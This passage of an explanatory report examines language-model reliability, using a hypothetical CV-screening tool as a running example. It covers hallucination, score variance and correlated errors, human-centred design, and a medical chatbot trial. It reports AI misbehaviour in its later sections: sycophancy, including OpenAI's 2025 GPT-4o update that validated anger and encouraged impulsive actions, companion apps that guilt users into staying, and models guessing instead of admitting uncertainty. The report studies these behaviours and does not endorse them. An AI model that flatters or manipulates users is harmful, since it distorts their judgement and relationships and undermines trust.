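The misclassification rate comes from a test in which half the statements are true and half are false. The last two terms are small when there are many more wrong answers than right ones and the model's probabilities fit its training data. Birthdays meet the first condition because each person has one correct date and 364 wrong ones. Birthdays also follow no pattern that would let a model work out one it has not learned, whereas models rarely misspell words because spelling has patterns they can learn. If 20% of the birthdays in the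 training data appear there only once, a model that has only been pretrained should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the data contain no errors.

Later training could teach a model to admit ignorance, and a model that always said "I don't know" would never hallucinate. Kalai and colleagues argue that models keep guessing because of how benchmarks are scored. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. If a model has a 30% chance of being right, guessing earns 0.3 points on average and abstaining earns nothing. With a penalty of one point for each wrong answer, guessing would earn an average of 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 points, so abstaining would be better. Kalai and colleagues want the main benchmarks to adopt such penalties. The four researchers, three of whom worked at OpenAI, put much of the blame on tests, although developers decide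 which scores to train for.

### Factual recall in late 2026

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a benchmark of factual knowledge, in effect subtracts the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of right ones. Declining to answer is not penalised. At the benchmark's launch in November 2025, the best models scored only slightly above zero (Artificial Analysis, 2025). Claude Fable 5.2 now leads with 67. The improvement is larger than the difference in scores, because the company has since removed questions that had become too easy.

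Fable 5.2 answers 79% of the questions correctly, and its net score of 67 implies that it answers about 12% wrongly. When it does not give the right answer, it therefore gives a wrong one more than half of the time instead of declining. That share is only 4% for two of Google's models, Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon. But a model can achieve a low share by declining most questions, and the third-lowest share, 8%, belongs to a very small model, LFM3-1.7B.

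These scores measure a model's recall, but the screening tool has the applicant's CV in its input. The main hallucination risk there is a written assessment that contradicts the CV, for example by leaving out a degree or inventing one. Models can contradict even very short inputs. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 to count the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", it answered two or three in all ten trials.

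### Answers about the news

The best-known study of how AI assistants answer questions about the news is now mainly of historical interest. For the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a joint study with the BBC, journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assessed answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 14 languages. They found significant problems in 45% of answers, sourcing problems in 31% and major accuracy problems in 20%. Gemini did worst, with significant problems in 76% of its answers. The overall results were still somewhat better than the BBC's own from earlier in 2025. The EBU was still citing the 2025 figures in July 2026, although developers had released newer models by then, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026).

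Later tests with simpler questions found higher accuracy. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026) describes a test of six chatbots over two weeks in February 2026. Each chatbot answered 2,100 multiple-choice questions, in six languages, about BBC reports published the same day. The best, Gemini 3 Flash, got 95.6% right. Average accuracy was between 88.9% and 91.3% for five of the BBC services but 79.3% for the Hindi one. Accuracy was 16–17% lower when the chatbots had to answer in their own words. As *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) acknowledges, BBC articles are prominent in web searches, so chatbots would probably do worse on questions about less visible publishers' reports.

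The researchers also put one false detail into each of a set of questions about US and Canadian news. Accuracy, which had been between 88% and 96%, fell to 70% for Grok 4 and 19% for GPT-5. Chatbots coped much better with falsehoods spread by China, Iran and Russia in an August 2026 test by the broadcaster NPR and the company NewsGuard. The testers put 30 questions to six chatbots and four search engines (Abu-Fadel (2026), in *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds*). The chatbots mostly debunked the claims and did better than the search engines, while the AI summaries above search results did worse (Huo (2026), in *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*). A prominent piece of propaganda may be easier to recognise than one altered detail in an ordinary question.

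The British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks. Its *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* covers 22 of those questions. Many answers were accurate, and none repeated the central falsehoods on sensitive civic topics. Some chatbots gave outdated information as current, or described rules from one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere. A few were inconsistent from one day to another.

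### The same CV, scored seven times

Developers can often turn off the randomness in a language model's output, but small rounding differences remain because a provider's servers process requests in batches of varying size. These differences can change a word, and a change early in an answer can alter everything after it.

In *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?*, Ul Haq, Rigoni and colleagues (2026) measured the effect on a task almost identical to the screening tool's. They had four models score each of 572 CVs from 11 occupations against a job description seven times, with the same instructions each time. Two of the models, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol, are general language models from OpenAI. The other two, JEV and Laya, are "decision models", which choose among fixed options and don't write text.

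| Model | Typical variation in a CV's score (out of 100) | "Fit" or "not fit" labels that differed from the CV's usual label | Share of the usual top five missing in a given run |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 4.1 points | 5.6% | 29.6% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 1.4 points | 1.7% | 18.3% |
| JEV | 0.5 points | 0.7% | 2.9% |
| Laya | 0 | 0% | 0% |

The same application often gets different scores on different runs. Even a difference of a point or two can change a shortlist, because candidates near the cut-off have similar or equal scores. With GPT-6.1 Sol, nearly one in five places on the shortlist depended on the run. An employer who uploaded the same CVs twice could therefore interview different people without noticing anything wrong with either list.

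The screening firm could average several runs, at a higher cost, or use a decision model. But Laya, while perfectly repeatable, was not robust. When the researchers added a name, or a line about gender, ethnicity or origin, to a CV in Laya's top five, the CV dropped off the shortlist between 12% and 24% of the time.

Random variation also complicates tests for bias. The same additions removed between 4% and 15% of GPT-6.1 Sol's top five, which is less than the change from running the model again. A firm that compared one run with the added details and one without them could mistake chance for discrimination, or miss real discrimination.

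### Wording, order and layout

Changes that should not matter can also affect results. In *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) tested four models on 210 résumés for 14 jobs. When a model compared two résumés, its choice depended significantly on which one came first. Numerical scores for single résumés generally reflected differences in qualifications better than pass-or-fail decisions, which supports the screening firm's decision to use a score.

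*When AI Should Not Decide* (2026) tested an automated job interviewing system on 27 groups of answers, each containing the same answer worded in several ways. One version of the system gave matching recommendations within 23 of the groups. Another did so within 25, but in one of the remaining two it advanced one wording and rejected two others. These were early tests on invented answers, and the judgements that the wordings were equivalent were provisional.

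Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*, found much larger effects in small, older open models. They created 102 fictional candidates and presented each one's qualifications in five ways, including polished prose and text with simulated extraction faults. Changing the presentation altered 28% to 46% of decisions about which of two candidates was better. A fifth of the comparisons were between equally qualified candidates, where a changed decision matters less. In one model that they examined in detail, the largest effect came from layout faults, the kind that two-column CVs cause in the screening tool.

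In the same study, simple keyword matching changed only 4–5% of decisions, but it identified the stronger candidate less than half the time. The test also favoured keyword matching, because the rewriting left most of the keywords in place.

Extra guidance can make a model less accurate. ODI, a British research institute, found that models answered questions about UK public services less accurately when the prompt included examples to follow. If the screening firm wanted to add sample assessments to its instructions, it would have to test their effect on accuracy.

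### Have agents become more reliable?

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested agents built on 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They divided reliability into four dimensions:

- consistency: an agent behaves the same way when it repeats a task;
- robustness: it copes with technical faults, changed data formats and reworded instructions;
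- predictability: its stated confidence matches how often it succeeds;
- safety: it seldom breaks rules, and does little harm when it does.

The agents attempted 165 general research tasks from a benchmark called GAIA and 26 airline customer-service tasks from one called τ-bench. The researchers left out 24 other airline tasks because earlier work had found errors in them. Each agent tried every task five times. The measure of consistent outcomes is:

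consistency on a task = (2 × share of attempts that succeed − 1)²

The measure is meant to be independent of accuracy, so five successes out of five score 1, and so do five failures. Four successes score 0.36, and three successes score 0.04.

Accuracy rose considerably over the two years of model releases in the study, but overall reliability rose only slightly. Reliability improved moderately on the airline tasks and hardly at all on the research tasks. Consistency was low for every model, and smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones or more so. Many models still did worse when users reworded a request. Models' stated confidence had become more realistic, and recent models broke fewer rules. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violations.

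This version of the study, from the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, corrects an earlier preprint's mistake in calculating consistency. The newest models it tested, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, date from April and May 2026, so the results do not cover the current generation. Agents may fail less often than they did two years ago because they are more accurate, but users may find the remaining failures almost as hard to anticipate. In a submission to NIST, the Princeton University team noted that benchmarks measure accuracy almost exclusively, while NIST's own framework treats reliability as fundamental.

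### When the provider changes the service

On 25 August 2025 Anthropic updated the software that runs its models, and some answers from Claude Opus 4.1 got worse for 56.5 hours. Willison explains in *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality* that Anthropic's policy is not to change a released model without changing its version number. The model had not changed, so the version number stayed the same and didn't alert customers to the problem.

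Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* attributes poor answers from Claude in August and September 2025 to three infrastructure bugs. The company had found the first complaints hard to distinguish from the usual variation in user feedback. Its incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), records the problem as resolved on 17 September.

The model gave worse answers for 56.5 hours in August, or 7.6% of the month. If every answer during that time had been bad, correct service would have been available for at most 92.4% of the month, even though the model kept responding. The true figure is higher because the fault affected only some requests.

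A second series of faults affected Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in spring 2026. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) reports that three separate changes reached different users at different times, so their complaints did not match. One change was meant to clear the model's older reasoning once, after a session had been idle for an hour, but a bug cleared it again on every later turn (Willison (2026)). Another instructed the model to write at most 25 words between tool calls. According to LeadDev, this instruction measurably reduced code quality, and Anthropic withdrew it after four days.

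Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* states that these changes did not affect the API, through which other companies' software uses the model. But a company using the API could easily make the same kind of mistake itself, for instance by telling the model to keep its assessments of CVs short.

The screening firm could detect such changes by scoring the same 100 CVs every day. If the variation that Ul Haq and colleagues measured is independent from one CV to the next, the average score should vary by about 0.1 points with GPT-6.1 Sol and 0.4 with GPT-6 Luna. A one-point fall would be obvious with GPT-6.1 Sol but could be chance with GPT-6 Luna. The firm should also look at the largest individual changes, because an average can hide a fault that affects only a few CVs.

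Rabanser and colleagues also tested how agents handle interruptions by simulating timeouts, server errors and refused connections in 20% of the agents' calls to other software. Most agents coped well, but the test was mild. Under the published procedure, automatic retries resolved about nine in ten faults, so only about 2% of calls failed permanently, whereas in a real outage every call fails until service returns.

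### Looking things up and declining to answer

Retrieval means finding relevant documents and giving them to the model with the question. In the test that Stanford HAI describes, chatbots that found the correct article almost always answered correctly. Over 70% of the wrong answers came from finding nothing useful or using a different source on the same topic. The weak results in Hindi had the same cause. The chatbots understood the language but often answered from English pages, most often from Wikipedia.

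The screening tool's input already includes the right document, the CV. The firm could require the model to quote the passage that supports each claim, and use ordinary software to check that the quoted words appear in the CV. This would catch an invented degree, but not a real one that the model ignored or misjudged.

Abstaining reduces errors but leaves some questions unanswered. In the interview study, one version of the system made a recommendation in 79 of 108 cases, and 10.1% of those recommendations disagreed with the reference answers. The other version made 105 recommendations, of which 14.3% disagreed with the reference answers. The screening tool could likewise refer doubtful CVs to a recruiter.

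This helps only if the model is unsure when it is likely to be wrong. In the agent study, Claude models' stated confidence matched their success rates fairly well, but on the research tasks, agents' ability to tell their own successes from their failures had not noticeably improved. Recognising a problem also doesn't guarantee a correct answer. Gemini 3 Pro flagged 80% of the false details in the Stanford questions but answered only 55% of the questions correctly.

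### Why a vote among models helps less than expected

Taking the majority of several answers works best when the mistakes are independent. Renting models from three companies may not ensure this, because companies train their models on much of the same text and by similar methods.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models make the same mistake, using 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. In a second set of 349 models, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company shared more errors. More accurate models also shared more errors, even across companies, which suggests that the problem may grow as models improve.

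The researchers also had 20 models rate 1,800 pairs of CVs and job descriptions, and compared a sample of the ratings with human ones. The errors of two models of average accuracy from different companies had a correlation of about 0.65, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means identical errors. All the models date from before mid-2025. People also disagree about how well a CV suits a job, so some of the measured error may come from the human raters.

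A simple calculation gives an idea of the effect on voting. Assume that each of three models is wrong 10% of the time. In a share *r* of cases all three are right or wrong together, and in the rest they err independently. The correlation between their errors is then *r*:

majority wrong = *r* × 10% + (1 − *r*) × 2.8%

| Correlation between the models' errors | Majority is wrong |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2.8% |
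| 0.3 | 5.0% |
| 0.65 | 7.5% |
| 1 | 10% |

If errors are independent, voting removes nearly three-quarters of them. At a correlation of 0.65, it removes only a quarter, for three times the cost. The correlation was measured on ratings, not yes-or-no decisions, so the third row is only a rough guide to what the screening firm could expect.

Agreement between models is weak evidence that they are right, because they can share the same mistakes. In *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models* (2026), different models' scores for the same CVs had an average correlation of 0.92. Much of that agreement was probably correct, since the candidates fell into a strong group and a moderate one. Finding the shared mistakes would require comparing the scores with human judgements or later job performance.

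Shared mistakes also affect people who apply to many employers. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 employers that each used a randomly chosen model and interviewed the top quarter of the same applicants. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with 0.3% if the employers had ranked people at random. Many of those applicants may have been less qualified. But when one model underrates a good applicant, the next employer is also more likely to overlook them, even if it bought its tool from a different company.

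## Human-centred design: requirements, practice and evidence

A person can misunderstand a language model's accurate answer, or leave out facts the model needs to produce one. Designers can find such problems through human-centred design, because it involves testing with users. Governments use the term "human-centric AI" and some computer scientists use "human-centered AI", but both terms mean something different from human-centred design.

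### A design process, a political aim and a theory of control

ISO 9241-210, *Ergonomics of human-system interaction* (2019), is an international standard for human-centred design. It gives requirements and recommendations to people who manage the design of interactive systems, and it covers a system's whole life. ISO reviewed the standard in 2025 and kept it unchanged.

The standard has six principles. Designers base their work on an explicit understanding of users, tasks and surroundings. They involve users throughout, let users' evaluations drive the design, and repeat the process as often as necessary. They consider the whole experience of using the system, and their team combines several disciplines. driftsys' *ISO-9241-210*, a short reference page, names four activities, which the screening firm might carry out like this:

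1. Understand the context of use. The firm watches recruiters at work and learns that many have one afternoon for several hundred CVs.
2. Specify user requirements. For example, a recruiter must be able to find the reason for a low score within ten seconds.
3. Produce design solutions, such as a page that shows each score beside the CV passages that support it.
4. Evaluate the solutions against the requirements. Recruiters try the page on realistic tasks, and if they fail, the firm returns to an earlier activity.

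Human-centred design aims for usability, which ISO divides into three parts. Effectiveness is how accurately and completely users achieve their goals, efficiency is how much time and effort they spend, and satisfaction is how well the experience meets their needs and expectations. If recruiters finish in an hour and like the tool but overlook good applicants, the tool is efficient and satisfying but not effective. However, this depends on how the firm defines the goal, and the same tool would be effective if the goal were only to shorten the list of applicants.

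Article 1 of the AI Act promotes "human-centric AI", which is a political aim. The OECD principles similarly call for AI that respects human rights and democratic values. Both texts set goals for AI but give no method for designing it. Other writers use the term more loosely. *AI_TAF* (2025), a paper on risk assessment, applies it to a method that examines, among other things, the maturity of the teams that build AI.

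"Human-centered AI" is a theory about control from the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman. Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, treats automation and human control as separate scales and argues that well-designed systems can have a lot of both. Engineers had often used a single scale, on which more automation meant less human control. A phone camera's software, for example, sets the focus and exposure, while the photographer frames the shot and can override the settings. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026) explains that the theory also identifies two failures, too much automation with too little control and too much control with too little automation. Shneiderman accepts that some situations need full human control or full computer control.

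A screening tool built on Shneiderman's theory would read every CV automatically but let recruiters set the criteria, change their weights and watch the ranking change. Hurried recruiters, however, may never open the settings. Agents are harder to control because a person cannot follow dozens of actions a minute, so designers have to choose the points at which the agent stops and waits. Only tests with users can establish whether a design achieves what Shneiderman describes.

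### What the AI Act and NIST require

For high-risk systems, the AI Act regulates the results of design more than the process. Under Article 13, in the amended text that Osborne Clarke reproduces, deployers must be able to interpret a system's output and use it appropriately. The instructions must be concise, complete, correct, clear and "comprehensible to deployers". Where appropriate, they must also give the system's performance for particular groups of people and explain how to interpret its output. Article 14 requires systems to be designed, with suitable interface tools, so that people can oversee them effectively.

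Article 16 adds a duty to comply with the accessibility requirements of two directives. The Web Accessibility Directive covers public bodies' websites and apps, and the European Accessibility Act covers a list of products and services, mainly for consumers. It is unclear how much either directive adds for recruitment software sold to a private employer.

Article 9, on risk management, comes closest to requiring a study of users. Providers must consider the technical knowledge, experience, education and training they can expect of the deployer, and the "presumable context" of use. They must also assess foreseeable misuse and test the system before sale against metrics and thresholds set in advance. But a provider can presume a context without observing users, and the tests "may include" real-world conditions but need not. These articles do not expressly oblige the screening firm to observe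 recruiters or test its tool with them. Article 95, as adopted in 2024, leaves stakeholder participation in design to voluntary codes of conduct.

The Act may still require user testing indirectly. A provider can hardly show that recruiters understand its instructions if no recruiter has read them, and an authority could reject documentation based on the opinions of the provider's own staff. The unfinished European standards on transparency and human oversight could settle whether user testing is required. Until they do, a small firm can reasonably read the Act either way, and it costs less to assume that testing is not required.

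These duties also cover only high-risk systems. A general chatbot that people consult about headaches or marriages normally falls outside them.

NIST pays more attention to process. Its framework recommends that organisations set up ways for users and affected communities to report problems and appeal against results, and that they use this feedback to evaluate the system. People who take part in evaluations should represent the relevant population. NIST's generative AI profile also includes the risk category "human-AI configuration", which covers poor interactions between people and systems. Experts may avoid a useful system unnecessarily, while other people may rely on it too much (automation bias) or become emotionally entangled with it. The profile also covers the risk that a model may give logical-looking steps for a wrong answer, which can make users trust it more. But NIST's framework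 is voluntary, and so is ISO 9241-210 unless a contract or another law requires it. None of these texts therefore expressly requires the screening firm to study its users and test with them.

### How developers involve users

In 2019 Microsoft published eighteen guidelines for human-AI interaction. They include telling users what a system can do and how well it does it, and making its mistakes easy to dismiss or correct. This advice is easier to apply to a screening tool, which performs one task, than to a general chatbot, whose abilities are too many and too uneven to describe on a welcome screen.

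Users influence language models mainly through their ratings. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that during reinforcement learning, several "reward signals" score the model's responses on criteria such as correctness, safety and whether users like them. Before a release, the company also runs A/B tests, in which it gives the new version to a small number of users and compares their ratings and usage with those of other users.

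Such ratings come from far more people than a traditional usability test could include, though they record much less about each person. A thumbs-up shows that somebody liked an answer when they read it, but not what they needed it for or whether it turned out to be good advice. In ISO's terms, the developer measures satisfaction but learns little about effectiveness.

Developers can also have a model express uncertainty, so that users know when to check its answers. In a 2024 experiment, Sunnie Kim, Vera Liao and colleagues gave 404 people medical questions and a language model's answers, some of them wrong. When answers began with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", participants agreed with the model less often and were more accurate overall. This works only if the model expresses uncertainty when its answers are likely to be wrong. Explanations are another aid, though delivering them through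 a chatbot may not make them better. In *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?* (2026), participants corrected a flawed model's predictions, reducing its average error from about 121 to 99. Those who could ask a chatbot about the model understood it no better than those who had fixed questions and answers. The study was small and its results are preliminary.

Field trials test the whole system with people using it. In 2024, NIST launched a programme called ARIA (Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI) to evaluate applications at three levels: tests of the model, attempts by testers to make the application misbehave, and field tests in which people use it much as they normally would. The pilot tasks, such as planning meals and discussing television series without giving away the plot, carried little risk. The approach matters more than the tasks because an application can pass the model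 tests and still fail in the field.

### The Oxford trial of medical chatbots

The clearest evidence of such a failure comes from medicine. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne et al., 2026) reports a randomised trial with 1,298 adults in the UK, run between August and October 2024. Each participant read descriptions of everyday medical situations, such as a sudden severe headache. They chose one of five actions, from self-care to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions that might explain the symptoms. Three doctors had agreed on the right action for each of the ten scenarios, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

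The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. Three groups consulted a chatbot based on GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. The control group could use whatever they would normally use at home, mostly search engines and trusted sites such as the National Health Service's. Each group supplied 600 responses. The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models.

| Model | Named a relevant condition when tested alone | Mentioned one while talking to a participant | Chose the right action when tested alone |
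|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

Participants who used these models did much worse than the models alone. They named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. The control group did just as well at choosing an action and had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition.

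Information was lost both from user to chatbot and from chatbot to user. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the user's first message left out important details, though seven of those users supplied more later. Two people described the symptoms of a bleed on the brain in very similar words, and the chatbot told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. When a chatbot mentioned a relevant condition, many participants still left it out of their answer. The chatbots suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. In participants' final lists, 38.7% were correct, which is only slightly higher, so participants were not picking out the correct suggestions.

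Tests without human participants would not have revealed the problem. The models scored well on questions from medical licensing exams, in several cases above 80% on topics where fewer than 20% of participants succeeded. Bean and colleagues also had a language model play the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people, and their scores on a given scenario did not predict how real people would do on it. This result is a good reason for a small firm not to rely on a language model to play the recruiter in its usability tests.

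The participants were acting out scenarios, not feeling ill, and all the conditions were fairly common. The models tested alone also had an advantage because they received the complete written scenario, while participants had to decide which parts to pass on. But patients at home have to make the same decision. In its announcement of the study, the Oxford Internet Institute compared the testing it wants for AI with the clinical trials required for new medicines.

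### Would newer models do better?

All three models are from 2024 and have long been outdated. Bean and colleagues expected newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks but did not know whether people using them would benefit. The question affects many people. In a 2026 poll cited by *CARE-Bench* (2026), 32% of American adults said they had used chatbots for health information in the past year.

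Later models have not clearly improved at advising people on where to seek care, even when researchers test them alone. In *ChatGPT Is Still Not Good Enough at Giving Care-Seeking Advice*, 16 ChatGPT models assessed 45 cases ten times each. The best, o1-mini, was right 78% of the time, and newer models were not better overall. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) reports tests from April 2026 on 112 psychiatric cases. Under one set of instructions, GPT-4o chose the right level of urgency in 42.0% of cases, GPT-5 in 45.5% and GPT-5.4 in 42.9%, but these differences could be due to chance. None of the three missed any of the 28 emergencies. On average they overrated urgency, which is safer for patients than underrating it but sends people to hospital unnecessarily.

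The result for ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's consumer health service, is more alarming but also more doubtful. CARE-Bench cites a study in which the service underestimated the urgency of 51.6% of clear emergencies. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) points out that this figure comes from only four cases, each in 16 variants, and argues that the test format contributed to the failures.

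Trials with people are rarer. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) compared laboratory novices who had only the internet with novices who also had the leading models of mid-2025. The models made no significant difference to how many of the 153 participants completed a core set of tasks. Experts may benefit more. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 doctors made 736 decisions about skin conditions with a model's help. Their accuracy improved, though they accepted some of its wrong answers.

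None of these studies repeats the Oxford trial with models from late 2026. A chatbot that asked for missing details, as a doctor does, could remove much of the gap, because many of the failures began with an incomplete description. Only another trial with real users can show whether current chatbots do this well enough. The Oxford percentages may be obsolete, but the trial still shows that high benchmark scores are not enough evidence that people will make better decisions.

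### Flattery: when users prefer the worse system

In the Oxford trial, a test with users revealed a fault. User tests can also hide faults such as sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with users or flatter them too much, because people like it and give the model better ratings.

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. The model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. The company explained that it had made several changes that each looked beneficial, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together, it said, these changes weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company wrote that it had focused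 too much on short-term feedback.

OpenAI had tested the update with users, who liked it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but no test before release measured sycophancy specifically. OpenAI chose to rely on the good A/B results over the testers' impressions. It has since promised to treat behaviour problems as reasons to block a release, even when the metrics are good.

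Other models had the same tendency. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* and found that they endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. They also tested the models on posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly. When the forum had decided that the poster behaved badly, the models sided with the poster 51% of the time.

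In one of the team's experiments, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic model. After a single conversation, those who used the sycophantic model felt about 25% more "in the right" and were about 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. In the 2025 preprint of the same article, Cheng and colleagues reported that participants rated the sycophantic answers about 9% higher in quality. They also trusted that model more and were more willing to use it again. In separate experiments with written scenarios, neither a more machine-like tone nor a statement that the reply came from an AI significantly reduced the effect on people's judgement, so labelling the chatbot is unlikely to solve the problem.

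*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a longer study, in which 1,364 Americans spent three weeks either discussing personal matters every other day with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or using no chatbot. By the end, users of the sycophantic chatbot were nearly as inclined to seek advice from it as from friends and family. They were also slightly less satisfied with their real social contacts than users of the neutral chatbot (5.51 against 5.70 out of 7), though they did not spend less time with other people. In another experiment by the same team, 500 people tried all three chatbots without knowing which was which, and 54.6% wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. They tended to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. People who preferred the challenging chatbot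 more often said that it gave the most objective advice.

The measured harms are mostly changes in feelings and intentions, so nobody knows how many friendships flattery has damaged. The size of the harm also depends on what flattery is compared with. In the scenario experiments, Cheng and colleagues compared it with replies that told users they were wrong. Ibrahim and colleagues compared it with a neutral chatbot in a further study of 1,099 people, and found that one conversation did not make users blame the other person more.

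ISO's definition of usability can deal with this case only if the evaluator defines the user's goal carefully. A flattering adviser is satisfying and easy to use, and it is also effective if the user's goal is to feel better. It may well fail if the goal is to settle a quarrel, and the evaluator would have to find out whether the quarrel was settled. What people say they want is a better guide here than which chatbot they choose. Ibrahim and colleagues asked 228 people what they looked for in advice. The respondents wanted emotional support and validation much more from people close to them than from AI, but wanted practical information about equally from both.

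Developers can also ask users about sycophancy directly. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), participants rated chatbots on uncritical agreement, fawning and excitement. Their ratings very clearly distinguished highly sycophantic chatbots from less sycophantic ones, especially on uncritical agreement. Users can apparently recognise flattery when asked about it, even though they may reward it when asked only whether they liked the answer. However, the chatbots in the study differed sharply, and users may not notice milder sycophancy.

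The screening tool's assessments could shift towards the recruiter's own opinion. For example, it might rate a CV more highly because a recruiter wrote "I liked this one" beside it. The recruiter would probably find the tool perceptive, and the applicant with the better CV would lose the interview. The firm can test for this by submitting the same CV with a favourable comment, an unfavourable comment and no comment, and comparing the average scores. Each version should be submitted several times because scores vary even when the input is the same.

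### Manipulative design and dependence

OpenAI did not intend its model to flatter people so much. Some products pressure users more directly. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), by Julian De Freitas and colleagues, examined how popular companion apps, which offer a simulated friend or partner, replied when users said goodbye. More than a third of the replies used emotional tactics, such as making the user feel guilty for leaving. In experiments, these tactics kept people in the conversation much longer, out of curiosity and anger rather than enjoyment. A company that measured only time spent in the app would count the longer conversations as a success. A satisfaction survey might reveal this problem, although it would hide the problem of flattery.

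The AI Act prohibits purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, but only if they materially distort people's behaviour and cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. A companion app that exploited a lonely user's guilt might meet that test. Ordinary flattery that results from training on user ratings probably would not, because each instance does little harm and nobody planned it.

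Evidence on dependence is weaker than evidence on flattery. *How a Chatbot's Response Style Shapes a Classroom* (2026) summarises a four-week randomised trial by Fang and colleagues, who assigned people to different conditions of chatbot use. The assigned condition had no significant effect. People who used the chatbot more were lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and more likely to use it in problematic ways. The trial cannot show whether heavy use made people lonelier or lonelier people used the chatbot more, because participants decided how much to use it.

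### Recruiters use the tool, but applicants live with the results

Usability tests normally involve the people who operate a system, who for the screening tool are recruiters. Recruiters want a short list of good candidates quickly, whereas applicants want the tool to read their CVs correctly, and perhaps a chance to object if it does not. If the firm followed ISO 9241-210 with recruiters alone, it could produce an excellent tool for recruiters that still misread two-column CVs.

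Under the standard itself, designers should also take account of people whom a system affects indirectly. The AI Act protects applicants mainly by placing duties on others. Providers must reduce risks to applicants' fundamental rights and consider whether the system is likely to harm children or other vulnerable groups. Their instructions only have to be comprehensible to the deployer. As adopted in 2024, the Act also requires employers to tell applicants when a high-risk system is used to make, or help make, decisions about them, but this notice gives applicants no say in the system's design.

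Involving applicants can improve the product as well as the procedure. If the firm showed a few dozen people the text its software had extracted from their CVs, anyone with a two-column layout would immediately see the jumbling that recruiters miss. The firm could also build this check into the application form, so that every applicant could correct the text before the model scores it. The employer would have to agree to this, since applicants deal with the employer and not with the firm.

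Studies of participatory design, in which affected people help make design decisions, suggest that it can work. For *WeBuildAI* (2019), Min Kyung Lee and colleagues worked with a charity in Pittsburgh that delivers donated food. Donors, volunteers, recipient organisations and staff each built a model of how they thought the charity should allocate donations, and the system counted each model's output as a vote on where a donation should go. The process improved the distribution of food and made the procedure seem fairer. It also exposed inconsistencies in the staff's earlier decisions.

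Hiring is a harder setting. The charity's participants disagreed about priorities, but they all wanted the food to reach people who needed it. Job applicants compete with each other, so each has a reason to favour criteria that suit their own CV, and the employer pays for the tool. Applicants can still agree on some things, such as correct text extraction and a way to report errors. For views on scoring criteria, a firm could ask people who are not applying for the job.

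Most projects give participants much less power than the charity did. Fernando Delgado and colleagues reviewed published projects and interviewed 12 researchers and practitioners for *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (2023). They found that developers mostly consult people on limited questions and seldom let them decide what a system should do or whether to build it. For the screening firm, that would mean asking applicants how to word a rejection email, but not whether a career break should lower their score.

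## What counts as human oversight

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) defines human oversight as the supervision of a system by at least one person, who typically has the authority to influence its operation or effects. That person might step in while the system is running, reverse a faulty decision, or change settings to improve later results. Job applicants, for example, have little say in the design of a screening tool, so once an employer uses one, they depend on somebody there to notice its mistakes.

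Several people can share the work of oversight. In a division of labour like the one in *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a recruiter would check individual scores, an expert would review borderline ones and the firm's developers would look for patterns over months. A compliance officer would make sure the recruiter's complaints reached the developers.

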